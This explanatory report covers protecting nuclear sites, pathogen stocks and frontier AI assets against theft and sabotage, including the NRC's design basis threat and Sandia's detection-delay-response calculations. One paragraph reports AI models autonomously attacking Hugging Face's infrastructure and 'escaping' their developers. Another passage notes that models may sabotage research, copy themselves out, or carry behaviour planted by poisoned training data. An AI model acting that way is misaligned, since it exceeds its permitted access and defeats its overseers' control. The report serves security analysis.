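# Protecting advanced AI systems and sensitive biological research against sabotage and theft

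## What is being protected, and from whom?

Nuclear power stations, chemical works and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens hold materials that could kill large numbers of people in the wrong hands. Their operators guard them against deliberate attack. In many countries, regulators describe the attackers a site must be able to defeat (the nuclear industry calls this the design basis threat), require protection to match, and check that it works. In recent years the same concern has reached AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time, own files and know-how that criminals and foreign governments want and that a saboteur could corrupt.

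### Security and safety

Safety is protection against accidents, and security is protection against people who intend harm. The two overlap, since a thick concrete wall keeps radiation in and intruders out, but they require different ways of calculating risk.

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails. If a plant has two independent pumps and each fails once in every hundred times it is needed, both will fail together about once in ten thousand. Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method in engineering safety, combines such figures to estimate a failure rate for the whole plant. Two locked doors do not fail independently when one intruder is trying to get past both. An intruder who has learned to open the first has probably learned to open the second, particularly if one badge works both, and an intruder who can open neither will look for another way in, such as a window. Multiplying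 the doors' failure probabilities therefore gives a reassuringly low figure that is a poor estimate of the risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a case where the standard method leads to the wrong defence. An attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst using the standard method would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend spending everything against B, because that saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for the split.

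But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Four times in ten it would not, and the attacker turns to A, which the defender has left unprotected. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000. If the attacker's research could only shift the odds slightly, the conventional answer would still be right. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender usually does not know. An attacker who can guess the defender's risk ranking makes the problem worse, because he can avoid whatever ranks highest.

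A committee of the US National Academies similarly criticised the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment for modelling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, accepts that the probability of an attack is very hard to quantify. For planning, it suggests that a state may assume an attempt is certain and assess only how the defences would perform. The resulting "conditional risk" is useful for comparing sets of defences against the same attacker. It is much less useful to a government deciding how to divide money between reactors and chemical works, because an attempt may be more likely against one than the other.

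### Theft and sabotage, outsiders and insiders

Theft is taking an asset, and sabotage is deliberately damaging or corrupting it. The same object can be a poor target for one and a good target for the other, as the IAEA illustrates with reactor fuel. Fresh fuel made of highly enriched uranium is a serious theft risk because a bomb-maker could use it, but blowing it up would release little radiation. After use in a reactor, the fuel is dangerous to handle and so harder to steal, but a saboteur could contaminate the surroundings by dispersing it. The agency therefore grades the two risks separately. It also warns against relying too heavily on radiation to deter theft, since some attackers have shown they are willing to die.

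An insider is a person with authorised access who steals, sabotages or helps an outsider. Insiders can use their authority and knowledge of the site to get round measures that would stop a stranger, and they can take material a little at a time over months. Their advantage is even greater in a laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Biosecurity* (2012), a training course, points out that an outsider who knows nothing about a laboratory may struggle to find the right vial even where physical security is poor. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

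Attackers also differ in capability. A lone amateur has public tools and little money. Criminal groups can buy expertise, bribe staff and wait, though they generally want a return on their investment. Terrorist groups may have fewer technical skills but accept losses that a criminal would not. States are the most capable, and the strongest of them form the top of five classes into which RAND, a US research organisation, divides attackers on AI developers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for stopping that top class, describes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with budgets of up to $1 billion and methods well ahead of anything public. Ranking attackers by capability doesn't show how often each kind tries.

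Potential attackers now include AI systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure in July 2026, and how OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider.

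### What an attacker can take or damage

Nuclear material is the easiest of these assets to count, but its owners still lose track of it. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that until 2004 official records listed at least a pound of plutonium and 45 pounds of highly enriched uranium, on loan from US military stocks, as securely stored when they were missing. Another of the Center's investigations started from three seizures outside Russia since 1999 of highly enriched uranium in identical packaging. The Russian government had not acknowledged that any was missing.

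Such cases are a small part of the official record. Governments reported 4,626 incidents with nuclear and other radioactive material to the IAEA between 1993 and 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In many of those cases the material is still missing. Most of what goes missing is industrial and medical sources rather than material for a bomb, and about 8% of all incidents were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*.

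Pathogens are harder to keep count of because they multiply. A thief needs only a small sample and can grow the rest, and a vial gives off no radiation for a detector at the door to pick up. A Sandia National Laboratories training course uses a scenario in which a laboratory installs a computerised inventory and finds that three vials of a horse virus, which can also kill people, are missing. The retired scientist who was responsible for them thinks they were probably destroyed when a freezer broke down eight years earlier, but nobody listed the freezer's contents, so the laboratory cannot confirm this. The course concludes that a pathogen inventory cannot be expected to reveal a theft, and that its purpose is to discourage theft by making a named person answerable for each item.

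A thief can copy a digital asset perfectly and leave the original in place. The main digital asset is model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model; whoever copies them can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because nothing goes missing when weights are copied and a theft could go unnoticed. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how used to build AI models, are even harder to pin down. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that these insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads rather than held in any one file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on.

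Estimates of harm are rougher than the rest. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) collects several. A 1975 report for US nuclear regulators estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause about 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. The 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet Union killed 68 people within six weeks, while one paper estimated that the escape of a potential pandemic pathogen could kill tens of millions. These figures describe accidents, and an attacker who chose the time and place might cause more or less harm. There is no comparable record for AI. The concern with stolen weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), is that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

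| Asset | Can an attacker copy it? | Would the owner notice? | Can the owner recover it? | What harm could follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | No | Usually, if the accounts are accurate | Sometimes, by finding the material | A nuclear explosive, or local contamination |
| A reactor | No; the risk is sabotage | Damage at once; tampering with data or controls perhaps later | Repair may take years, and a release cannot be called back | Radioactive release beyond the site |
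| A pathogen stock | Yes, by growing more | Often not | Not reliably; the thief may have grown more | From a few infections to a pandemic |
| Biological know-how | Yes | Rarely | No | Help in making or altering a pathogen, for someone with the skill and materials to use it |
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Only if monitoring catches the transfer | No | Use of the model without safeguards; loss of the developer's lead |
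| Algorithmic insights | Yes, even from memory | Rarely | No | Rivals catch up; dangerous capabilities become easier to build |
| A training run (the computation that produces the weights) | Its data, code and saved versions, yes | A crash at once; hidden corruption perhaps never | Yes, from a clean saved version, if the developer knows when the corruption began | Lost time and computing power, or a model with a hidden flaw in every copy |

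The middle columns affect how defenders spend their effort. The IAEA lists locating and recovering missing material among the four objectives of a national protection system. Police may be able to recover a stolen container of uranium and undo the loss. No one can undo the theft of a copied file, so defenders have to stop the copy before it leaves the building. The owner of a sabotaged training run can restore it, but may never learn that it was sabotaged. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers training inputs because an attacker could poison them or use them to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

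### Grading, layering and writing the rules

No operator can guard everything to the highest standard, so a graded approach gives stricter protection to assets whose theft or sabotage would do more harm. The IAEA sorts nuclear material into Categories I to III by type, enrichment, quantity and whether it has been in a reactor. For example, if two buildings each hold 4 kg of highly enriched uranium, each would fall into Category II. But if one raid could take all 8 kg, the agency would have the site treat the combined material as Category I.

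AI developers have begun to grade their models in a similar way. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security level 2 for a model that could give a certain amount of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research itself. The framework keeps the level for cyberattack capability at 2 partly because stricter security would hold back innovation too much. The nuclear categories, by contrast, are based on the material and not on the operator's convenience.

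Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not let an attack succeed. For instance, a site that relies on both electronic sensors and patrolling guards can still detect an intruder who has disabled the sensors. The IAEA asks for this independence in each of detection, delay and response. Two doors that open with the same badge lack it. Designers have to create independence deliberately and keep checking it, since an attacker will look for whatever the layers share.

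Regulators can write these demands as prescriptive or performance-based rules. A prescriptive rule specifies the security measures, such as a perimeter fence around every store of dangerous chemicals. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as allowing only authorised people to reach the chemicals, and lets each site choose how to achieve it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, give the example of a university that keeps such chemicals in one building on an open campus, where controlling access to the building makes more sense than fencing the grounds. The US rules for high-risk chemical sites set 18 performance standards until their legal authority lapsed in 2023.

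Prescriptive rules are simpler to follow and inspect, and they don't require the government to share secret threat information with operators. But an operator can install everything on the list and still be open to attack, and the IAEA observes that responsibility then lies mainly with the state that wrote the list. Performance-based rules put the burden on the operator and allow trade-offs, such as weaker barriers with a faster armed response, but they require real expertise from both regulators and operators and a way to test the result. Many regulators combine the two approaches.

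### Why a firm left alone spends too little

The case for having rules rests largely on who bears the loss. In an invented example, a break-in would cost a company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a new security measure would lower its probability by one percentage point. Each year, the measure would be worth $10 million to the company and $110 million to society as a whole. If it costs $50 million, a company that considers only its own losses will turn it down, even if it is careful and well informed. Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind the US rules for nuclear and chemical sites. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that pays for security falls behind rivals that do not.

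AI developers have a strong but limited commercial incentive to guard their model weights and algorithmic insights, which are their most valuable property. The leading companies also have money, skilled engineers and published security commitments. A chemical company that stops a terrorist gains little beyond avoiding damage to itself, whereas an AI company that stops a thief also keeps its lead. But the incentive is only as large as the value of that lead, so it does not cover the harm a criminal might do to third parties with a stolen model. Defending against a state may cost more than any one company could justify to its shareholders. Former employees of frontier developers have said that security was lax because the companies did not want to slow down.

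How far private incentives fall short depends on how much harm a stolen or corrupted model could do to people outside the firm. Mitch and colleagues point out that AI, unlike nuclear or electric power, has little history of security failures from which to estimate this harm. They add that overly strict rules could shut out smaller firms and slow larger ones.

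## How does a regulator decide which attackers a site must withstand?

A government that wants companies to protect the public as well as their own property has to tell them how much protection is enough. No site can defeat every possible attack, and an order to keep out terrorists would not tell a plant manager how many guards to hire or how far from the reactor to stop a truck. Nuclear regulators therefore set a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to withstand. The term comes from engineering, where designers plan for an earthquake or flood of a specified size.

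### From intelligence reports to a legal duty

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and writes a description of the threat they must withstand. It starts with evidence about real attackers, which it gets from intelligence and law-enforcement agencies because it gathers none itself. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the NRC's threat specialists monitored terrorist activity worldwide, reviewed the threat twice a year and used a screening tool to judge whether a particular capability belonged in the description.

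The specialists use this evidence to list the attackers' attributes: their number, training, weapons, vehicles, inside help and means of attacking computers. RAND's five classes of attacker on AI developers are a rougher list of the same kind. The NRC said in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice explaining its current rule, that it considers tactics potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and that other federal agencies review the result. The NRC does not try to describe the worst case.

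To estimate how many attackers a plant might face, NRC analysts studied the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few very large ones. They compared the results with the small number of known attacks on protected sites and with terrorist training manuals. The US government's terrorism report for 2001 described the September 11 attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, which made the largest group five people, while the FBI called them a single act by four teams, which made it 19. Several people told the NRC that plants should be ready for a number comparable to the 19 hijackers, and others suggested up to two dozen. The NRC rejected the comparison and kept its own figure secret. According to GAO, the figure rested partly on a judgment that several terrorist cells would not necessarily converge on one plant.

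The commissioners who head the NRC then decide how much of the threat a private company must defend against. They set the limit at the largest force they think private guards can reasonably defeat. This is a policy judgment, and most disputes about the method concern it.

Before a company can get a licence to run a reactor, it must write a security plan showing how it will defeat the threat, and the NRC must approve the plan. Inspectors later check that the company follows the plan and stage mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. The same threat applies to all comparable plants, but each plan fits its site. For example, a plant on a navigable river must plan for attacks by boat.

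The IAEA recommends that its member states follow a similar sequence. Intelligence services, police and other bodies first contribute to a national threat assessment. Officials then exclude groups that lack the intention or ability to attack nuclear sites, summarise the rest as a representative set of attributes, and adjust that set for policy reasons, including how cautious the government wants to be and what protection would cost. The agency recommends a full design basis threat for Category I material and for sites where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For lesser risks, a state may use a more general threat assessment. Each state sets its own threshold, so neighbouring countries with similar reactors can require quite different protection.

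### What 10 CFR 73.1 requires

Section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1) currently describes two threats that certain US nuclear sites must guard against. The first is radiological sabotage, which means damaging a plant or its fuel in a way that could expose the public to radiation. Power reactors must be able to prevent it, and so must Category I fuel plants, which handle the material most useful for a bomb. The second is theft or diversion of that material. This threat applies only to the fuel plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers used reactor fuel a poor target for thieves.

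The public descriptions of the two threats are almost identical. Both assume a determined attack by force, stealth or deception. The attackers may come as one group, several groups or individuals, through one entrance or many. They have good training, including military skills, and are willing to kill or die. They know the plant well enough to find the equipment that matters, and they have automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents and vehicles for land and water. Someone inside may help them passively, by passing on information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the violence. The rule separately lists an internal threat, a cyber attack, and vehicle bombs on land and water, which may accompany an assault. It gives no further detail about the cyber attack.

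The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of their bombs are in restricted documents, not the public text. Only people with clearance and a need to know may read these documents, which describe the adversary's characteristics and how defending against sabotage differs from defending against theft. Because the documents are guidance, the NRC can update them as the threat changes without rewriting the regulation, provided the updates stay within the regulation's wording.

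Critics called this secret rulemaking, because the NRC had shown drafts to the industry's trade association and two state governments but not to the public. The industry wanted the guidance made part of the rule so that companies would have a say in later changes. The NRC replied that the public text contains every binding requirement and that people had been able to comment on attacker numbers and weapons without the secret details. That is a fair account of the legal position, but the guidance matters more in practice, because a plant manager with only the public text would not know how many attackers to prepare for.

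The NRC also makes exceptions where the rule's categories fit badly. In 2005, Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba plant. Because of the plutonium, the plant would have had to defend the assemblies against the theft threat. But each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Less than 6% of the fuel by weight was plutonium, so a thief would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough for a bomb. The NRC exempted the plant from several of the anti-theft requirements. It also exempts research reactors from having to defend against either the theft or the sabotage threat, even if they hold Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium, because it considers the risk to the public relatively low.

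### How the threat grew

The design basis threat has been part of the regulations since 1979, according to an NRC guide to the rule. Its major revisions followed attacks or intrusions. After terrorists detonated a vehicle bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 and a driver forced entry to a nuclear site that same year, the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the threat.

The attacks of September 11 led to a larger change. The 9/11 Commission found that the original plan for the attacks had included nuclear plants among its possible targets. On April 29, 2003, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb, and gave them until October 29, 2004 to put new security plans into effect. The industry's trade association put the cost of all security improvements since the attacks at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites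 then operating.

Congress wanted the new threat written into the regulations, so the Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the NRC to revise the rule and consider twelve factors, though the NRC did not have to adopt any of them. The final rule, which took effect in April 2007, included some of the factors, left others to separate measures, and excluded attack from the air.

| What Congress told the NRC to consider | What the NRC did |
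|---|---|
| The attacks of September 11, 2001 | Required defence against several groups using several entrances |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added a cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Several coordinated teams with many members | Covered several groups in the text; kept the numbers secret |
| Help from several employees | Dropped wording that implied a single insider |
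| Suicide attacks | Spelled out an assumption it had made since the first threat |
| Attacks from water and air | Added boats and waterborne bombs; left out aircraft |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons; added the waterborne bomb |
| Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added knowledge of which equipment to attack |
| Long-lasting fires | Treated fire as a result of an attack; relied on separate orders |
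| Attacks on shipments of used fuel | Relied on a separate order and planned another rule |
| Plans to protect the public after an attack | Left these to emergency planning |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate theft threat |

### Enemies of the United States

A much older rule limits what the government can require of operators. Under 10 CFR 50.13, a plant need not defend itself against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. It makes the country's armed forces responsible for attacks that usually only a foreign military could carry out, and leaves the company responsible for lesser ones.

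The division was easy to apply to Cuban bombers but harder to apply to al-Qaeda, which was an enemy of the United States but had no air force or army. Critics said that the phrase "enemy of the United States" had become too vague to mark the limit of a company's duties. The NRC did not use it in 2003 to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. In 2007 it explained that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them. An attack can therefore exceed the design basis threat even if it doesn't come from an enemy of the state, and the NRC could expand the design basis threat if private guards gained better weapons.

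In practice the identity of the attacker still matters. When the NRC (2026) proposed looser rules for handling sensitive security information, it argued that the existing rules did not suit the American standard's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". Meeting that standard does not show that a plant could stop a foreign state's special forces or its best hackers.

Defending against aircraft is the clearest example of a task that the NRC leaves to the state. Of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule, about 820 asked for protection such as steel "beamhenges", lattices of beams and cables that would stop an airliner before it reached the reactor. The NRC rejected the idea. It argued that shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons, and that someone would have very little time to identify the plane as hostile and get permission to fire. It relied instead on airport security and the armed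 forces to prevent an attack, and ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from one. Detailed studies of a limited number of plants found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. A later rule required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an aircraft impact.

### Whether industry drew the line

The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that critics of the NRC's security rules were most concerned with the nature of the design basis threat. GAO had found the NRC's process for developing the 2003 version generally logical and well defined. The number of attackers in that version was close to what the NRC's threat specialists had first recommended, but the weapons were not close to their recommendation.

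GAO traced the difference to two decisions. The specialists showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some weapons would be too expensive to defend against or belonged to an enemy of the United States. The specialists then dropped some weapons from their recommendations. Later, the commissioners removed two more that the specialists thought attackers could plausibly use against an American plant. The commissioners had no written criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defeat, so an outsider could not check their reasoning.

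NRC officials told GAO that the specialists had changed their advice because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the industry's objections. In its formal reply, the NRC (2006) denied that its decisions were arbitrary. It argued that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' judgment, and that their votes and written instructions already recorded their reasons. It said it had consulted the industry while still drafting its description of the threat because the work was urgent after September 11, and that it had since returned to consulting only after drafting.

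GAO concluded only that the process "created the appearance" of changes made to suit the industry, without claiming that they were. Danielle Brian, head of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, calling the report shocking and the industry's influence inappropriate. GAO's evidence does not establish that the influence was inappropriate, since the specialists might have changed their minds after hearing good arguments, but without criteria, nobody outside the NRC could tell whether they had.

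Under a 1987 court decision, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The NRC said in 2007 that it had not considered cost, and that it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards' weapons. Those limits explain why a plant need not shoot down an airliner, but not how many attackers it should expect, because a company can lawfully hire more guards. A judgment about what is reasonable to ask of a private company is likely to include what it can afford. A government following the IAEA's process can weigh cost openly, whereas the NRC's commissioners have to defend the same kind of judgment without mentioning cost.

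### Attackers just beyond the line

Attackers who learn any fixed standard can plan to exceed it. If a regulator required every site to defeat six attackers, for example, a terrorist group that learned the number could send seven. This is a good reason to keep the number secret, but secrecy is weak protection because hundreds of guards and managers must know roughly what they are training for.

The NRC argues that guards facing a larger force than they had planned for would keep fighting, losing effectiveness only gradually, while police and federal agencies came to help. It also refused to define exactly where the company's responsibility ends and the government's begins, preferring that they plan together and use whatever resources an attack requires.

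This is plausible for fences and guards, since those that slow six attackers would also slow seven, though how much probably varies from site to site. Two plants could both pass a test against six attackers, one with guards to spare and the other barely, and both would count as equally secure under the standard. A regulator could measure the difference by testing sites against somewhat larger forces and recording how quickly the defence fails. The results would help the government decide which plants most need outside help.

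Some critics wanted a federal guard force to close the gap completely. The NRC has no power to create one. It also argued that armed federal officers working beside company staff would divide command in an emergency, when both would be responsible for keeping the reactor safe. It considered the plants' private guards well trained and more closely regulated than those of any other civilian industry.

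### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale and to make its security rules less burdensome and more responsive to "credible risks". The NRC announced its proposed security changes on June 23, 2026. *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), from Nuclear News, compares the 253-page proposal to an omnibus bill because it covers subjects as different as random drug testing and used fuel storage.

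The NRC's proposal would keep the design basis threat in 10 CFR 73.1 as the standard for reactor security. It would mainly change what a plant must prevent the attackers it describes from achieving, and how. In its press release, the NRC (2026) described a move from decades-old prescriptive requirements to performance-based ones that would suit new reactor designs and technology. For example, an existing rule sets a minimum level of outdoor lighting so that guards can see intruders, but under the proposal a plant could use sensors that work in the dark. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and almost all of this would go to the industry.

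At present, a nuclear plant must prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of its used fuel. The new aim would be to prevent any release of radioactivity above a reference dose, which existing licensing rules set at 25 rem for a person at the site boundary over two hours. The NRC proposes this because some new reactors have no conventional core. Existing plants could meet the new aim by continuing to protect the core. If they chose the new approach instead, a defence would count as successful even if the core were damaged, provided the containment building held.

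Plants that chose the new aim would have to look for "achievable target sets". A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to cause a release. For example, if either of two pumps can cool a reactor, attackers have to disable both. The set is achievable if the attackers in the design basis threat could defeat it and nobody could then prevent a release above the reference dose. A reactor that had no achievable sets even if guards and operators didn't intervene would be exempt from most of the physical security rule, but would still have to meet cybersecurity and some staff-screening requirements. If it had no achievable sets only because guards or operators could intervene, it would have to keep the security measures that allow them to do so.

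Other changes affect how plants respond to an attack. The NRC would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. A plant could rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the NRC's prior approval. Plants would hold fewer drills, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Dry-cask stores of used fuel that are separate from an operating reactor's protected area could follow a different rule, which does not require defence against the design basis threat. The NRC would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout its security rules. It decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice.

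The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the plan in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, said the plan's clear aim was to save reactor owners money. The group objected that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that cause a larger radioactive release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It also argued that local police have other duties, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. Lyman linked the proposal to the recent closure of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which was created after September 11. The group welcomed stricter protection for certain nuclear fuels, including a more highly enriched type that many experimental small reactors would use and that could help terrorists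 build a bomb.

The objection about Three Mile Island is strong. Part of that reactor's core melted, but the containment kept most of the radioactivity inside, and the reference dose is far above official estimates of what anyone nearby received. The objection about police is weaker than it appears, because a plant would still have to show that it could defeat the design basis threat, and the NRC would have to approve any plan that relied on outside forces alone. How much these requirements protect the public depends on how strictly the NRC judges such plans, and the proposal would reduce the drills that supply some of its evidence. The NRC justifies the reduction by the good record of existing plants. It has asked for comments on whether it should also apply to new operators, who have no such record.

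The NRC had not issued a final rule by late November 2026, so the existing requirements still apply. Public comments closed on July 27, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's schedule, gives January 12, 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. The first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order instead lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects when they apply for a licence, as gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*. In February, the NRC had already abandoned three planned rules that would have strengthened security for used fuel and for a deep underground repository, citing the president's order as one of its reasons, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent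 fuel* (2026).

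## How is a site or machine designed so that an attack fails?

Once a regulator has set the design basis threat, the operator has to show that the attackers described in it would fail. Almost no barrier can hold out indefinitely against people with tools and explosives, so engineers treat an attack as a race between the attackers, who need time to reach their target and steal or sabotage it, and the guards, who need time to stop them.

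### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers divide protection into three functions. Detection means noticing the attackers, confirming that the alarm is real and telling the guards. Delay means slowing the attackers with walls, locks and distance. A cap on how fast data can leave a computer network similarly slows a digital thief. Response means getting enough guards to the right place and stopping the attack.

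A site detects an intruder only if a sensor picks them up, its signal reaches the control room, and the person there judges the alarm to be genuine. Matter, Rodriguez and Snell (2007) multiply the probabilities of these three steps in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a training course from Sandia National Laboratories. If the probabilities are 95%, 99% and 90%, the site detects an intruder about 85% of the time. A perfect sensor would raise this to 89%, while staff who never dismissed a real alarm would raise it to 94%.

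Delaying intruders before they are detected helps little, because the guards don't yet know they are needed. Suppose intruders spend ten minutes cutting through an outer wall that has no sensor, then set off an alarm at an inner door, three minutes from their target. If the guards need four minutes to respond, they arrive too late, even though the site delayed the intruders for thirteen. The wall may put some attackers off, but it gives the guards no extra time unless it has a sensor. An alarm on the target itself may be very reliable and still leave the guards no time to act.

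The critical detection point is the last point on the attackers' route at which an alarm still leaves the guards time to arrive. To find it, an analyst starts at the target and works outwards, adding up the time each obstacle would take, until the total exceeds the guards' response time. A sensor nearer the target than this point raises the alarm too late, however good it is. The response time includes checking the alarm, calling the guards, collecting weapons, travelling and taking up positions. Matter and colleagues recommend using a time the guards can reliably meet, which is usually longer than their average. Attackers who know the site will try to move quietly up to the critical point and hurry after it, when being noticed matters less.

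### Calculating the chance of stopping an attack

Sandia's formula combines the race with the fight that may follow:

**effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation**

Interruption means enough guards confront the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means the guards then kill, capture or drive off the attackers. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor detects the attackers in time, which equals one minus the chance that all the sensors up to the critical point miss them.

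For example, suppose an intruder crosses a fence with five minutes of work left, and the fence's sensor has a 0.8 chance of detection. The next sensor, on the building's door, has a 0.9 chance of detection when the intruder has three minutes left. If the guards need two minutes to respond, an alarm from either sensor gives them enough time. The chance that both sensors miss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the probability of interruption is 0.98. If the guards would win 85% of the time, effectiveness is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.83.

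If the guards move to a more distant building and need four minutes to arrive, they can no longer catch an intruder first noticed at the door, so only the fence sensor can detect one early enough.

| Guards' response time | Sensors that count | Probability of interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Fence and door | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 4 minutes | Fence only | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 6 minutes | Neither | 0 | 0 |

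As guards take longer to respond, the site loses the use of its better sensor first, because that sensor is closer to the target. The calculated result also falls in steps. A response time of two and a half minutes gives the same result as two minutes, but one over three minutes gives a much lower result. Real times vary from one attack to the next, so the actual decline is more gradual, and some versions of Sandia's software allow for this variation.

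This calculation covers a single route, and a typical site has hundreds. Analysts draw the site as nested areas and list every door, wall, duct and gate between them. They also look for places where an intruder could skip a layer, such as a wall that an inner vault shares with an outer corridor. Software then finds the route with the lowest probability of interruption, and the analysts rate the whole site by that route because they assume attackers will find it too. If a route over the roof has an effectiveness of 0.5, the site is also rated 0.5, even if a better fence sensor is installed on another route. For theft, the analysts may also have to consider the way out, and a site with 200 ways in and 200 ways out has 40,000 combinations.

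### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If both send their alarms through one cable and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of disabling it, the probability of interruption falls from 0.98 to about 0.88, and effectiveness from 0.83 to 0.75. An analyst who doesn't know about the shared cable will still calculate the higher figures.

Multiplying the two probabilities also ignores how the guards' arrival time affects their chance of winning. Guards who arrive with three minutes to spare can take cover and wait for colleagues, but with only ten seconds they must fight at once. Matter and colleagues multiply a route's probability of interruption by a crude estimate of who would win the fight, but they call this method "now-discredited" and use it only because a short course has no time for anything better. For nuclear sites in the United States,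 analysts instead write detailed attack scenarios and test them with simulations and force-on-force exercises. They still calculate the probability of interruption, partly to find the routes that most need a scenario.

The most serious omission is an attacker who adapts. Rating a site by its weakest route accounts for attackers who choose their route well, but only from the routes and tactics the analyst has listed. Attackers may impersonate staff instead of breaking in, create a diversion to draw the guards away, or wait for a night when a sensor is out of order. Each of these changes the formula's inputs. An employee who already works beside the target may never pass the sensors, so the course analyses insiders separately.

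An effectiveness of 0.83 is therefore a poor forecast of how many attacks would fail. The measure is much better for comparing two designs, because errors in the estimates often affect both in the same way. A plant manager can use it to estimate whether a second sensor or a stronger door would help more.

### Finding the equipment that matters

A reactor has too many pumps, valves and cables for guards to protect each one. Designers therefore use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event, such as a release of radioactivity, and branches into the combinations of failures that would cause it. Safety engineers use fault trees to study accidents, and an early report from Sandia Laboratories applied them to attacks, with separate trees for sabotage of a reactor, a release from a running reactor and sabotage of a single component.

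A simplified reactor might have two cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and one electrical supply for both. An attacker can stop the cooling by destroying both pumps or by destroying the supply. To prevent this, the defender has to protect at least one item in each set of targets, which here means the supply and only one of the pumps.

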